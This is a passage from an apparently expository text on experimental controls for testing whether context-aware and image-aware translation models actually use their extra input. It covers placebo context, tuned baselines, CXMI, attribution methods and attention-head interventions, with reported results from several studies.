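Scoring context-dependent words separately shows how much of a gain comes from those words, but the added input may not have caused it. A better-regularised model may translate pronouns better without using the previous sentence. To find the cause, researchers have to change the added input, the main input or the baseline and see what happens to the gain. Each change rules out only some explanations, so a convincing case usually needs several.

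### Seven controls

| Control | What the researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned baseline | Give the model without the added input equally good settings and equal training | Better settings can produce the same gain | Whether the other model uses the added input |
| Placebo in training | Train the same design on random or fixed text | The gain doesn't require relevant information | What a model trained on the real input does with it |
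| Placebo at test time only | Train on the real input, then test with a wrong one | The finished model responds to what the input contains | Whether the right input helps or the wrong one only harms |
| Removal at test time | Train on the real input, then test without it | The finished model does better with something in that place | Whether it needs the information |
| Matched noise | Replace the added input's vectors with random numbers of similar size | Disturbance alone can produce the gain | Whether the real input works the same way |
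| Hiding part of the main input | Delete words that the added input could help to recover | The model can use the added input when it has to | Whether it does so when the main input is complete |
| Dependent and independent cases | Measure the gain separately on cases that need the added input and cases that don't | The gain falls where the credited mechanism predicts | Which part of the added input the model uses |

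Tuning the baseline requires fewer resources than the other controls, but researchers have often neglected it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rethinking Document-level Neural Machine Translation* that some papers used dropout of 0.1 for the sentence-level model and 0.2 for the context-aware model. They retrained an ordinary sentence-level model at three dropout rates and compared it with the published scores of earlier context-aware models.

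| BLEU (Sun and colleagues) | Chinese–English talks | English–German talks | English–German news | English–German parliamentary debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, dropout 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 31.7 |
| Sentence-level, dropout 0.2 | 18.9 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 31.4 |
| Sentence-level, dropout 0.3 | 19.2 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 30.6 |
| Best earlier context-aware model | 19.1 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 30.4 |

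With the right dropout rate, the sentence-level model matched or beat the best context-aware model on every data set. The right rate was 0.3 for the three small data sets, which have between 205,000 and 236,000 sentence pairs, and 0.1 for the debates, which have 1.67 million. This fits the view that dropout helps by limiting overfitting, and no single rate gives a strong baseline on every data set. Using 0.3 everywhere would have lowered the baseline's score on the debates by 1.1 BLEU, which could have made context appear to help when it didn't.

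### Placebos in training and at test time

Researchers learn different things from a placebo in training and a placebo at test time. A placebo in training, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, shows how much of a gain doesn't require relevant context. A model that trains on real context and receives the wrong sentence only at test time already has whatever benefits training gave it, so its score shows only how the swap affects the finished model.

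Jean and Cho used both kinds in *Context-Aware Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained English–Russian models on the same two million subtitle examples as Voita and colleagues.

| BLEU (Jean and Cho) | Real previous sentence at test time | Random sentence at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random sentences | – | 29.23 |
| Trained on real previous sentences | 29.34 | 28.94 |
| The same, with an extra training term | 29.91 | 26.17 |

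A model with no context scored 29.16 BLEU, so real context gained 0.18. Random sentences in training produced 0.07 of that gain, leaving at most 0.11 for relevant information. The test-time placebo gives a larger figure, because the wrong sentence lowered the context-aware model's score by 0.40. The two results are compatible because the wrong sentence brought the score to 0.22 below that of the model without context. More than half of the drop therefore came from harm done by the wrong sentence rather than from the absence of useful information. These differences are small enough to be chance, and Jean and Cho report no repeated training runs. Still, their conclusion that the model made little use of the previous sentence seems right.

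They then added a term to the training objective to make the model rely more on context. For each word of the correct translation, let p be the probability that the model gives it with the real previous sentence, and q the probability with a random one. The penalty for that word is

max(0, log q − log p)

which is zero unless the random sentence serves the model better than the real one. A second penalty applies to a whole batch of examples unless the correct words are on average at least 10% more probable with the real sentences.

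With this term, the gap between the scores with right and wrong context grew from 0.40 to 3.74 BLEU. But a model can reduce the penalty either by raising p or by lowering q. The score with the right context rose by 0.57 and the score with the wrong context fell by 2.77, so most of the increase came from wrong context doing more harm. The 0.57 gain is a more promising sign of benefit, but it would be stronger evidence if Jean and Cho had also trained a model with the same term on mismatched context sentences, because the term may itself act as a regulariser.

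Appicharla and colleagues combined the two placebos in their 2023 experiments. On TED talks, the model trained on real context scored 20.4 BLEU with real context and 20.5 with random context, compared with 19.9 for the model trained on random sentences. If that half point isn't chance, the model learned something from real context in training that it could still apply when the test context was random. Researchers who ran only the test-time placebo would have missed this.

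Removing input from a finished model can give a very different result from retraining without that input, as an experiment in image recognition shows. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour. The accuracy of a finished classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels clearly contained most of the necessary information, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such images. However, the retrained classifiers are different models, so their accuracy doesn't show which pixels the original one relied on.

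### Comparing a model with itself

Fernandes and colleagues measure context usage by running one model with and without context. Their measure, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), applies to whole sentences the log ratio described earlier for single words. For N test sentences, each with a source sentence x, a human translation y and context C,

CXMI = (1/N) · Σ log [ q(yᵢ | xᵢ, Cᵢ) / q(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

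Here q is the probability the model gives to the human translation. A positive CXMI means the context makes the human translations more probable on average. If the model's probabilities were the true ones, CXMI could not be negative, because extra information never makes an ideal prediction worse on average. Context can make a real model's predictions worse on average, so its CXMI can be negative.

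The definition of CXMI allows different models in the numerator and denominator, but Fernandes and colleagues used the same model for both. Suppose a sentence-level model gives the correct word a probability of 0.20, and a better-regularised context-aware model gives it 0.25 with or without the context. Comparing the two models yields log(0.25/0.20) = 0.22, which looks like context usage. Comparing the context-aware model with itself, with and without context, yields log(0.25/0.25) = 0. The model must also be trained to work without context, or it would do badly when the context was removed and CXMI would be too high, so the researchers randomly varied the amount of context during training.

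CXMI is an average, so a small value can hide a large effect on a few words. If context raises the probability of the correct *sie* from 0.1 to 0.6, the log ratio for that sentence is about 1.8. If only one sentence in a hundred contains such a pronoun and nothing else changes, CXMI is about 0.018.

For models trained only on TED talks, the first context sentence raised CXMI most. Further sentences raised it less, and extra source sentences could lower it. Fernandes and colleagues checked CXMI against contrastive tests, item by item. It tended to be higher on items where context corrected a wrong choice, with a correlation of 0.37 on ContraPro and 0.32 on Bawden and colleagues' French pronouns. Modest correlations are to be expected, since CXMI covers every word of a sentence and the tests cover only the pronoun.

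### Making the context necessary

Models may ignore context because the current sentence usually contains enough information. Fernandes and colleagues countered this with context-aware word dropout, which replaces each word of the current source sentence with a placeholder during training, with a probability of 10% or 20%, and leaves the context intact. The model sometimes had to recover the missing information from the neighbouring sentences. (Researchers who study translation with images have hidden words in captions for a similar reason.) At test time the model received the complete sentence, and its CXMI was still higher than that of a model trained without word dropout.

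Hiding words is also a common way to regularise a model, so the researchers hid words from the sentence-level baseline too. The table shows averages over three training runs on TED talks. The context-aware model received the previous English sentence and its own German translation of that sentence.

| English–German (Fernandes and colleagues) | BLEU | COMET | ContraPro accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
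| Sentence-level, no words hidden | 26.4 | 0.083 | 43.0 |
| Sentence-level, 10% hidden | 27.3 | 0.159 | – |
| Context-aware, no words hidden | 26.9 | 0.090 | 61.1 |
| Context-aware, 10% hidden | 27.7 | 0.169 | 66.0 |

The context-aware model and the sentence-level model (second row) both gained 0.9 BLEU, and their COMET gains were almost equal. Regularisation is enough to explain the gains in both models, so they don't show that the context-aware model made greater use of context. The five-point rise on ContraPro is better evidence that the method improved its use of context.

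The missing ContraPro score in the second row matters more for another of Fernandes and colleagues' models, a multi-encoder model that encoded context separately. Word dropout raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 47.3%, and they concluded that it had started to use context. But one of their sentence-level models, trained on much more data, reached 46.6% without any context. On the French set, where a model without context can't beat 50%, the multi-encoder model's best score was 52.5%. That is five items out of 200 above the limit, which is weak evidence that it used context at all.

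Splitting training sentences, as Lupo and colleagues did, is another way to hide part of the main input. They estimated that about 40% of the resulting English–French examples needed context to connect an expression with its antecedent. On the same small German data set, splitting raised ContraPro accuracy from 47% to 60%, but BLEU only from 33.1 to 33.4.

Random context at test time removed nearly all of that gain on ContraPro, but lowered BLEU by only 0.3. On the French pronoun test, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 79%, again about the sentence-level score, and BLEU by 0.1. A researcher looking only at BLEU would probably have concluded that the models ignored their context.

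### A harmful swap doesn't prove a benefit

Mohammed and Niculae's results in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* show why researchers need to test with correct, wrong and no context. They tested two context-aware models, one that joined the sentences and one that used separate encoders. Both models received the earlier sentences along with their own translations of them, and both had also been trained to translate without context. For the wrong context, Mohammed and Niculae drew random tokens (words and word fragments) from the model's vocabulary.

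| English–German (Mohammed and Niculae) | Separate encoders | Joined sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, correct context | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| BLEU, random tokens | 23.7 | 20.2 |
| BLEU, no context | 23.7 | 23.4 |
| CXMI, correct context | −0.002 | +0.014 |
| CXMI, random tokens | −0.002 | −0.320 |
| ContraPro accuracy without context, % | 43 | 45 |
| ContraPro accuracy with context, % | 43 | 58 |

The model with separate encoders scored half a BLEU point above the sentence-level model's 23.2. But its score didn't depend on which context it received, or whether it received any, and context didn't improve its translation of pronouns. The half point must have come from training, the architecture or chance.

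The joined-sentence model lost about three BLEU points when it received random tokens, which Mohammed and Niculae took as evidence that it uses correct context. But its BLEU score was no higher with correct context than with none. COMET showed the same pattern, with 75.4 for correct context, 75.4 for none and 68.2 for random tokens. The harm from random tokens therefore shows that the model is sensitive to context, while the evidence of a benefit comes from ContraPro, where accuracy rose by 13 points. The small positive CXMI is consistent with a benefit, but only its sign is informative here because, as Mohammed and Niculae warn, CXMI values from models with different parameters are not comparable.

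So a model can score well without using its context, and using context doesn't always raise the score. Fernandes and colleagues found a stronger example of context use without a higher score among their models with more training data. One context-aware German model scored 80% on ContraPro, against 47% for the sentence-level model, but its BLEU score was lower (34.5 against 35.1).

Removing the added input can also mislead researchers if they run no other test. Mohammed and Niculae's French model with separate encoders scored 36.6 BLEU without context and 36.9 with it, but it also scored 36.9 with random tokens in place of the context. Either the difference is chance or the model does slightly better when anything fills the context's place.

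Other measures of context usage need a placebo for the same reason. In *Which Tokens Need Context?*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026) used software that links the words of a human translation to the corresponding source words. Putting the previous sentence in front of a German source sentence reduced the links between the source sentence's pronouns and the English translation by 13.4%. The researchers interpret such drops as a shift of responsibility from the source sentence to its context. But a random sentence reduced the links by 8.5%, and for English–Hindi, real and random context both reduced them by 11.5%. The software tends to link similar words even between unrelated sentences, so much of the apparent effect doesn't require relevant context.

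Sun and colleagues' model, which translated entire documents at once, also lost much more from wrong context than it gained from the right context. When the researchers swapped sentences between documents, the model lost between 1.8 and 2.2 BLEU on four test sets, and they concluded that it used the context. With the correct documents, however, its advantage over their well-tuned sentence-level model ranged only from −0.3 to +0.7 BLEU. The model did improve on a targeted test, where its accuracy on missing Russian verbs rose from 27% to 53%.

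### Are random inputs a fair test?

One objection to these placebos is that they are unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker and Mentch (2019) raise it in *Please Stop Permuting Features* against a common way of measuring an input's importance, which is to shuffle its values across examples and see how much the predictions worsen. If a medical data set includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one can create pregnant men. The model has to extrapolate to such cases, and its errors on them may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

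In a simulation demonstrating the problem, an outcome depended on one variable, x₁, plus a little noise. A second variable, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but was strongly correlated with x₁. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was trained on this data. Shuffling x₂ created combinations that were missing from the training data, such as a high x₁ with a low x₂. The forest's predictions for these combinations depended partly on x₂, so the shuffling made an irrelevant variable look important. A linear model didn't have this problem, because it extrapolates in straight lines.

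Neighbouring sentences are correlated in a similar way, since a report on a cocaine seizure is likely to mention police raids next. A random sentence breaks this connection, and a string of random tokens isn't language at all. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes limiting the swaps so that the new data points stay close to realistic ones. The paper reports that its restricted measures identify important variables much better than unrestricted ones.

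Mohammed and Niculae later used a milder swap for translation in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024). They tested the same kind of joined-sentence model with random tokens, real sentences from another document, and the correct context. This time the context included human translations of the earlier sentences.

| English–German talks, joined-sentence model (Mohammed and Niculae) | BLEU | COMET |
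|---|---|---|
| No context | 23.4 | 75.4 |
| Random tokens | 20.2 | 67.9 |
| Sentences from another document | 23.4 | 75.3 |
| Correct context | 23.6 | 75.4 |

The three-point loss disappeared when the wrong context was made of normal sentences, so the random tokens had evidently done harm because they were strange, not because they lacked the right information. The correct context improved these general scores by at most 0.2 BLEU.

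One experiment on ContraPro replaced only the antecedent with a random word of another gender. A model that takes the gender from the antecedent should then choose the original pronoun less often. In French, accuracy fell from 86% to 81%, compared with 77% without context, so the antecedent accounted for about half of the gain. In German, accuracy stayed at 60%, compared with 46% without context, so the model was using something in the context, but apparently not the gender of that noun. It may have relied on other clues, such as the article *eine*, which still indicates a feminine noun when only the noun is replaced.

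An edit is most informative when it changes the correct answer in a predictable way. Sun and colleagues tried this with a Chinese word for a head of government, which becomes "chancellor" in English for Germany and Austria but "prime minister" for Italy and France. They changed only the references to the country in the text. The whole-document model chose the correct title for all four countries, while the sentence-level model always wrote "prime minister". General regularisation can't explain a correct switch between titles. The test shows that the model can make this switch, but it covered only one passage, so it doesn't show how often the model does so.

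Researchers can also make the placebo familiar by including it in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that removing random words from text was much less disruptive for models that had trained on similarly reduced texts. But a model trained on too much irrelevant context may learn to ignore all context. In 2023, Appicharla and colleagues trained one model on an equal mixture of real and random context. It scored 23.1 BLEU on news with real context and 23.0 with random context, so unfamiliarity can't have hidden a benefit there. Their model trained only on real context didn't benefit from it at test time either, so the mixture may not explain the lack of benefit.

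### A short protocol

A researcher who wants to credit a gain to an added input could proceed as follows:

1. **Strengthen the baseline.** Tune it as carefully as the new model, give it the same amount of training and repeat both with several random seeds. If the gain disappears, the added input offers no measurable improvement on that score. If it remains, the new system is better, for reasons still unknown.
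2. **Train a placebo model.** Use the same design with real sentences from other documents. Any gain over the baseline doesn't depend on relevant information. Only the additional gain from real context can be due to what the context contains.
3. **Test the real-context model in three ways.** Give it the correct context, context from another document and no context. If it does best with the correct context, it benefits from relevant information. If it does worse with the wrong context but no better with the correct one than with none, the researcher can claim only that it is sensitive to context.
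4. **Separate the cases.** In each condition, score the words that need context separately from those that don't. If the gain is larger on the first group and disappears with the wrong context, the model is using context where it is needed.
5. **Edit the relevant fact.** Change the antecedent's gender, along with any articles that reveal it, and leave everything else alone. If the model's pronoun changes to match, it is using that information.

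A result at the fifth step supports a claim about pronouns. To attribute a particular share of a BLEU gain to pronouns, the researcher also has to put the old pronouns back into the new translations and measure how much of the gain is lost.

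## Can the mechanism be seen inside the model?

The controls in the previous section change what goes into a model and compare what comes out. Researchers can also examine the calculations in between to see whether a model that correctly translates "it" gets the pronoun's gender from the antecedent, which a test score can't show. But most internal measures only record what happens alongside a correct answer. To find out whether a part of the model helped produce that answer, researchers have to change that part.

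### Four kinds of internal evidence

An attention weight is the weight given to one word's vector in a weighted average. It doesn't measure how much the word contributes to the result, because the vectors differ in length. Suppose a model gives "bat" a weight of 0.8 and "hair" a weight of 0.2. If the vector for "bat" has length 0.1 and the vector for "hair" has length 2, their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the word with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. Also, later layers may not use the average.

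A gate value shows how much of the combined context vector enters the main computation, but not which words the vector came from or whether those words helped. Kim and colleagues' gate values therefore couldn't show what caused their gains. A gate near zero, as in some models that receive images, is more informative because it means almost none of the extra input enters the main computation.

Attribution scores estimate how much each input word contributed, through all the model's layers, to an output. Some methods trace contributions along every path through the network. Others use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one value inside the model changed slightly.

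In ablation, researchers disable a component and measure how the output changes. They can also intervene by strengthening a component. The other three measures can mislead. For example, a model may attend strongly to antecedents in short, simple sentences and translate those sentences well only because they are simple. Attention and accuracy would then rise together even if the attention had no effect. If researchers reduce the attention in the same sentences and accuracy stays the same, the attention wasn't necessary for translating them accurately.

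### Does attention find the antecedent?

Voita and colleagues designed their 2018 model so that information from the previous sentence could reach the translation only through one attention layer. Most of that layer's attention went to the markers at the start and end of the previous sentence. The researchers suggest that attention goes to these uninformative markers when the context isn't useful.

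They then checked which context word received the most attention from "it", leaving out markers and punctuation. Human assessors marked the antecedents in a sample of sentences whose context contained more than one noun. The word with the most attention was part of the antecedent in 72% of cases. Always choosing the last noun would have been right in 54%, and a program built to find antecedents was right in 77%.

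The improvements in translation fit this result. When "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, BLEU rose by 4.8 points if the correct Russian pronoun was feminine, 4.3 if it was plural and 1.9 if it was neuter. The gain was only 0.3 points for masculine pronouns, which the sentence-level model tended to choose by default. General regularisation would probably have spread the gains more evenly.

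This and the drop in BLEU when the researchers shuffled the context are good evidence that the model used antecedents. The attention weights alone would be much weaker evidence, because the model also attended heavily to the context when processing the word "I", yet BLEU did not improve on sentences where "I" was linked to a word in the previous sentence (30.1 without context, 30.0 with it). The attention maps also can't show every effect of context during training. The context encoder shared all but its last layer with the main encoder, so training on context could have changed how the model processed every sentence.

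Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, compared a model's attention with the words that human translators rely on. They asked 20 professional translators to choose between French pronouns and highlight the words that helped them decide. The translators chose correctly 78% of the time without context, 91% with the previous English sentence, 93% with the previous French sentence, and 96% with five previous sentences in both languages. They most often highlighted the pronoun's antecedent, usually in the French text, where its gender is visible.

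The model's attention matched these choices mainly in English, where the antecedent reveals less about gender than it does in French. In the encoder, which reads the English, 61% of the attention from the ambiguous pronoun fell on highlighted words, compared with 4% if the model had spread its attention evenly. In the decoder, 10% of the attention to earlier French words fell on highlighted words. The highlighted words are an imperfect standard, because two translators given the same context often chose different words (an average F1 of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical choices).

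Yin and colleagues next trained the model to attend to the highlighted words. BLEU rose by 0.54, and accuracy on a contrastive pronoun test rose by 14.7% in relative terms. These gains show that guidance from human choices can help. They are weaker evidence about how the unguided model worked, because the guidance changed the model's parameters and could have improved it in more than one way.

### Tracing a pronoun back to the context

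In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae used an attribution method called ALTI+ to compare their models. ALTI+ multiplies the contributions along each path from an input word to the output, then adds the products. If "bat" supplies 20% of one intermediate vector and 10% of another, and each vector supplies half of the output, then "bat" contributes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 15% of the output.

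They applied it to pronouns whose antecedent was one to five sentences back. The table also gives each model's accuracy at choosing between ready-made translations when it received context.

| Per cent (Mohammed and Niculae) | Antecedent's share, German | All context, German | Accuracy, German | Antecedent's share, French | All context, French | Accuracy, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined sentences | 2.86 | 78.1 | 58 | 2.59 | 76.2 | 85 |
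| Separate encoders | 0.07 | 2.4 | 43 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 75 |
| Sentence-level model, given context it was not trained on | 1.69 | 89.7 | 47 | 3.57 | 84.4 | 81 |

With separate encoders, almost all of the attribution went to the current sentence. This agrees with the behavioural tests, in which replacing or removing the context made almost no difference. Mohammed and Niculae caution that their model simply joined the outputs of its encoders, and that gated designs might use the context more.

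The last row shows why a large attribution share for context is not enough evidence of the mechanism. Context received 89.7% of the attribution in the German sentence-level model, yet its translations of whole talks were almost useless, at 3.5 BLEU. The share depends partly on length. With five earlier sentences in each language, context makes up roughly five sixths of the input, so a model that drew equally on every word would give it about 83%.

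The antecedent's 2.86% is also less impressive than its ratio to 0.07% suggests. Sentences in this test average eight or nine words, so the input is about 100 words. If the antecedent is one noun in each language, an equal share would be about 2%. By this rough estimate, the joined-sentence model gave the antecedent somewhat more than that, and the model with separate encoders gave it far less.

In French, the sentence-level model gave the antecedent more weight than the joined-sentence model did but was less accurate, so a larger share doesn't guarantee better pronouns. The shares also don't show whether the antecedent pushed the model towards the right pronoun or the wrong one.

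Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, address that last problem with a method called PECoRe, which has two steps:

1. **Find the words that depend on context.** The model translates a sentence with context. The researchers then compute how probable each word of that translation is when the same model doesn't receive the context. Words whose probabilities change a lot count as context-sensitive.
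2. **Find the cues.** For each context-sensitive word, the method compares the model's choice with the word it would have preferred without context. It then uses attribution to find the context words behind the difference.

In their example, the model translates a question about a group of women as *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* ("Are they at the hotel?"). Without context, it would continue *Sont-* with the masculine *ils*. The second step therefore identifies words that favour *elles* over *ils*, not words that only make some pronoun likely.

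The first step is an intervention because it removes the context while leaving the model unchanged, much as CXMI does for whole sentences. The second step is still an estimate. Sarti and colleagues compare the cues with human annotations, which tests whether the cues are plausible to people. The model isn't necessarily wrong when its cues differ from the annotations, because an article such as *une* can reveal a noun's gender as reliably as the noun itself. Even when a cue matches, the model may not have needed it.

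Information can also be present inside a model that makes little use of it. Manna and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* that translation models mostly ignored the available gender cues and followed stereotypes instead. Yet the attention weights in their encoders showed that all of the models encoded gender to some extent.

### Changing one attention head at a time

Each attention layer in a translation model contains several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual heads help the model choose pronouns. They further trained two existing translation models on talks with context. The smaller model, for English–German, has six layers with eight heads per attention block.

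They set the attention that a head pays from the pronoun to its antecedent to a chosen value C. Attention weights come from raw scores, and each weight is the exponential of one score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If the antecedent has m tokens, each receives the new score

log [ C / (m(1 − C)) × (sum of the exponentials of all other scores) ]

For example, suppose m is 1, the other exponentials add up to 9, and C is 0.99. The antecedent's exponential becomes 99 × 9 = 891, and its weight is 891/900 = 0.99. The other words' weights stay in the same proportions to one another. Setting C to 0.01 tests whether the model needs this attention, and setting it to 0.99 tests whether more of it would help.

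The most important head in the smaller model was the fourth in the last decoder layer, which attends from the German pronoun to the German antecedent. Setting its attention to 0.01 lowered accuracy on ContraPro by more than 10 points, and setting it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5. This is direct evidence that the head helps to choose the pronoun.

Many other heads attended to related words without affecting accuracy. Several attended from the German pronoun to the English "it", but only one or two of them affected accuracy. In the larger model, one encoder head linked "it" to its English antecedent, but changing that head made no difference for German. Some heads barely attended to the antecedent but improved accuracy by 2 or 3 points when forced to attend to it. The sentence-by-sentence correlation between a head's attention and accuracy was also a poor guide to its effect, because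 some heads with a low correlation had a large effect when altered.

Mąka and colleagues then trained individual heads of the smaller model to pay more attention to the antecedent, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the results for the most important head.

| Smaller model (Mąka and colleagues) | Pronoun accuracy before, % | With attention forced to 0.99 | After training the head | BLEU on talks, before and after training the head |
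|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence-level model | 81.5 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 32.4, 32.4 |
| With one previous sentence | 78.4 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 34.4, 34.5 |
| With three previous sentences | 79.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 34.6, 34.6 |

The first row is not comparable with the others because the sentence-level model's accuracy covers only items whose antecedent is in the same sentence. But the same head mattered in that model too. The model had apparently learned to connect pronouns with nouns before it received context, and the added sentences gave it more nouns to connect them with.

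All these results come from contrastive tests, so they depend on human translations of the earlier sentences. The researchers also note that a model trained with context from the start might develop different heads.

### Do the same heads matter for other languages and problems?

The larger model in the 2024 study also translated into French. Several heads behaved similarly in both languages, but the effects were smaller for French, where the model already chose 92% of pronouns correctly.

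Testing every head in this way is too slow for large language models. One of the models that Maka and colleagues studied in 2026 has 1,344 heads, and testing ten pairs of positions for each head on ContraPro would have taken about 5,800 hours of processor time. They therefore used gradients to select promising heads. For each item that the model got wrong, they calculated how a small change in each attention weight would affect the wrong pronoun's lead over the right one. They averaged the results, then forced attention to 0.99 only for the top 3% of combinations of head and position pair, which took about 175 hours.

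The gradients can help screen heads, but they don't replace the intervention. Gradients for single examples sometimes changed sign as the attention increased. Average gradients were more reliable, but they still ranked some unhelpful heads highly.

The study covered 50 combinations of model, target language and type of problem. The languages were German, French, Polish and Russian. The problems were pronoun gender, omitted verbs, formality and the grammatical case of nouns.

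- **General-purpose heads.** Each of the four models had at least one head that helped with several languages and kinds of problem. In the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, two such heads were in layer 18.
- **Omitted verbs.** Many of the same heads in that model helped in all four languages.
- **Pronoun gender.** The heads that attended to the relevant words were largely the same across languages, but the heads that improved accuracy overlapped much less.
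- **Formality and case.** No effect was statistically significant. The data didn't mark the relevant context words, so the researchers could test only attention to the corresponding word in the English sentence. Some models were also already too accurate to improve much.

The effect therefore held across languages for omitted verbs and partly for pronouns, but did not measurably hold for the other two problems. A researcher who relied on attention maps would have overestimated how much the languages share the pronoun mechanism.

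The researchers also looked at heads that attended strongly to relevant words but didn't help when strengthened. Weakening the two they tested across the full range made no significant difference to accuracy, though it should have lowered accuracy if those heads were already working as well as possible. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads do the same work. Such redundancy also limits what ablation can show, because if two heads can each supply the gender, removing either one alone may have no effect even though the model needs one of them.

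### From a pronoun head to a BLEU gain

Intervening on an attention head can support a more specific claim than a behavioural control can. Replacing the context shows that a model depends on something in it, while forcing one head's attention away from the German antecedent shows that this link affects the choice of pronoun. But the effect on a pronoun test doesn't show how much the head contributed to a gain in the overall score.

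Training the head in the 2024 study, for example, raised pronoun accuracy by 3.7 points in the model with one previous sentence, but it raised BLEU by only 0.1 on the talks and by only 0.17 even on ContraPro's own sentences. That model had scored 2.0 BLEU above the original sentence-level model, but it had also received extra training on talks, so the difference can't all be credited to context.

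In the 2026 study, training a head in the 1.7-billion-parameter model raised pronoun accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points in four experiments. BLEU on ordinary subtitles fell in all four, by 0.02 to 0.51, and COMET hardly changed. The researchers describe general quality as stable, but there is no sign that better use of antecedents raised either score.

These experiments measure the effect of improving a head. To learn how much the head already contributes to an aggregate score, researchers would need to weaken it and measure the loss in BLEU on a general test set, which neither study reports. The loss would probably be small, because pronouns that need context are rare in such sets.

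Li and colleagues' German models kept their whole BLEU gain without their context encoder, so the gain can't have come from heads that read the context during translation. To trace a side effect of training like this one, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained on placebo context. If the same pronoun heads were equally strong in both models, relevant context during training could not explain those heads.

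## Do images help for the reason given?

Researchers give translation models pictures for much the same reason they give them earlier sentences. The English word "glasses" is *verres* in French if people drink from them and *lunettes* if people wear them, and a photograph can show which translation is right. Models with pictures have often scored slightly higher than text-only models, and their makers usually said this was because the pictures resolved such ambiguities. Most of this research relies on one data set, Multi30K, which has about 30,000 English photo captions with translations into German, French and Czech. The captions average 12 words and describe simple scenes, so a translator may rarely need the photograph.

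### Giving a model the wrong picture

Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, tested three trained English–German systems on 1,014 captions. Each system translated every caption with its own photograph and then with a different caption's photograph. Elliott shuffled the photographs five times and compared the results using Meteor, which, like BLEU, scores similarity to a human translation, and the probability that each system gave to the human translation.

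| How the system uses the picture (Elliott) | Meteor, right picture | Meteor, wrong picture | Right picture significantly better on Meteor? | Right picture significantly better on probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the vectors of the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 | no | yes |
| Sets the decoder's starting state | 57.0 | 56.8 | yes | no |
| Attends to regions of the picture | 55.0 | 53.3 | yes | yes |

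Swapping the pictures affected every system's score on at least one of the two measures, but it affected both scores only for the system that attends to regions. Elliott's paper concludes that two of the three systems do better with the right picture, which matches the Meteor result. The abstract in the paper's official listing gives the number as one.

Elliott did not test the systems without a picture, and at least some of the difference between right and wrong pictures arose because the wrong ones made the output worse. One caption describes a man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck. With the wrong picture, the system that attends to regions described him as wearing a Hawaiian shirt instead. That system had the lowest score of the three even with the right pictures, though the systems differed in other ways.

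Elliott suspected that the problem lay in the data as much as in the models. The people who translated the captions into German had not seen the photographs, so their translations could not include anything that only the photograph showed. In the acknowledgements, Elliott recalls once claiming "indisputable evidence" that pictures improve translation, and is no longer sure of that claim.

### Hiding words that the picture shows

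If models make little use of pictures because the captions are complete, they should use them more when words are missing. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) by hiding parts of the English captions during training and testing. They compared a text-only model with three designs that also received pictures, and trained each three times.

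With complete captions, the three English–French translation models given pictures scored 70.7 to 70.9 on Meteor, not significantly different from the text-only model's 70.6. The researchers then hid only the colour words, about 3% of all words. All three models with pictures then led significantly, but by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. In the captions that had lost a colour, the text-only model supplied the right one 32.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the models that attend to regions of the picture. In a caption about a girl covering her face with a towel, where the towel's colour was hidden, the text-only model wrote white, while a model with the picture correctly wrote blue.

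Hiding the main nouns removed about a quarter of the words. The best design with images then outscored the text-only model by 4.2 points in French, 2.7 in German and 1.7 in Czech. When that design was given the wrong pictures, its French score fell by 9.7 points, to 5.5 below the text-only model.

In a third experiment, Caglayan and colleagues kept only the first few words of each caption. They also trained a placebo model that never received a matching picture. The table gives French scores, which I calculated from the differences they report.

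| Meteor, English–French (Caglayan and colleagues) | First 4 words | First 6 words | First 12 words | Complete caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pictures | 32.3 | 42.2 | 64.5 | 70.9 |
| Right pictures in training, wrong ones at test time | 25.9 | 36.7 | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| Wrong pictures in training and at test time | 28.4 | 39.3 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| No pictures | 28.6 | 39.6 | 63.9 | 70.6 |

With four-word captions, the model scored 3.7 points higher with the right picture than the text-only model did. With a wrong picture at test time, it scored 2.7 points lower than the text-only model, so comparing only right and wrong pictures would have put the benefit at 6.4 points. The placebo model did about as well as the text-only model at every caption length, so the gain with short captions must have come from what the pictures showed. Training with wrong pictures didn't help as regularisation,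 perhaps because these models already used dropout of 0.4 and 0.5.

These models could clearly use pictures. They had little reason to do so with complete captions, where the benefit shrank to 0.3 points.

### A smaller model and a closed gate

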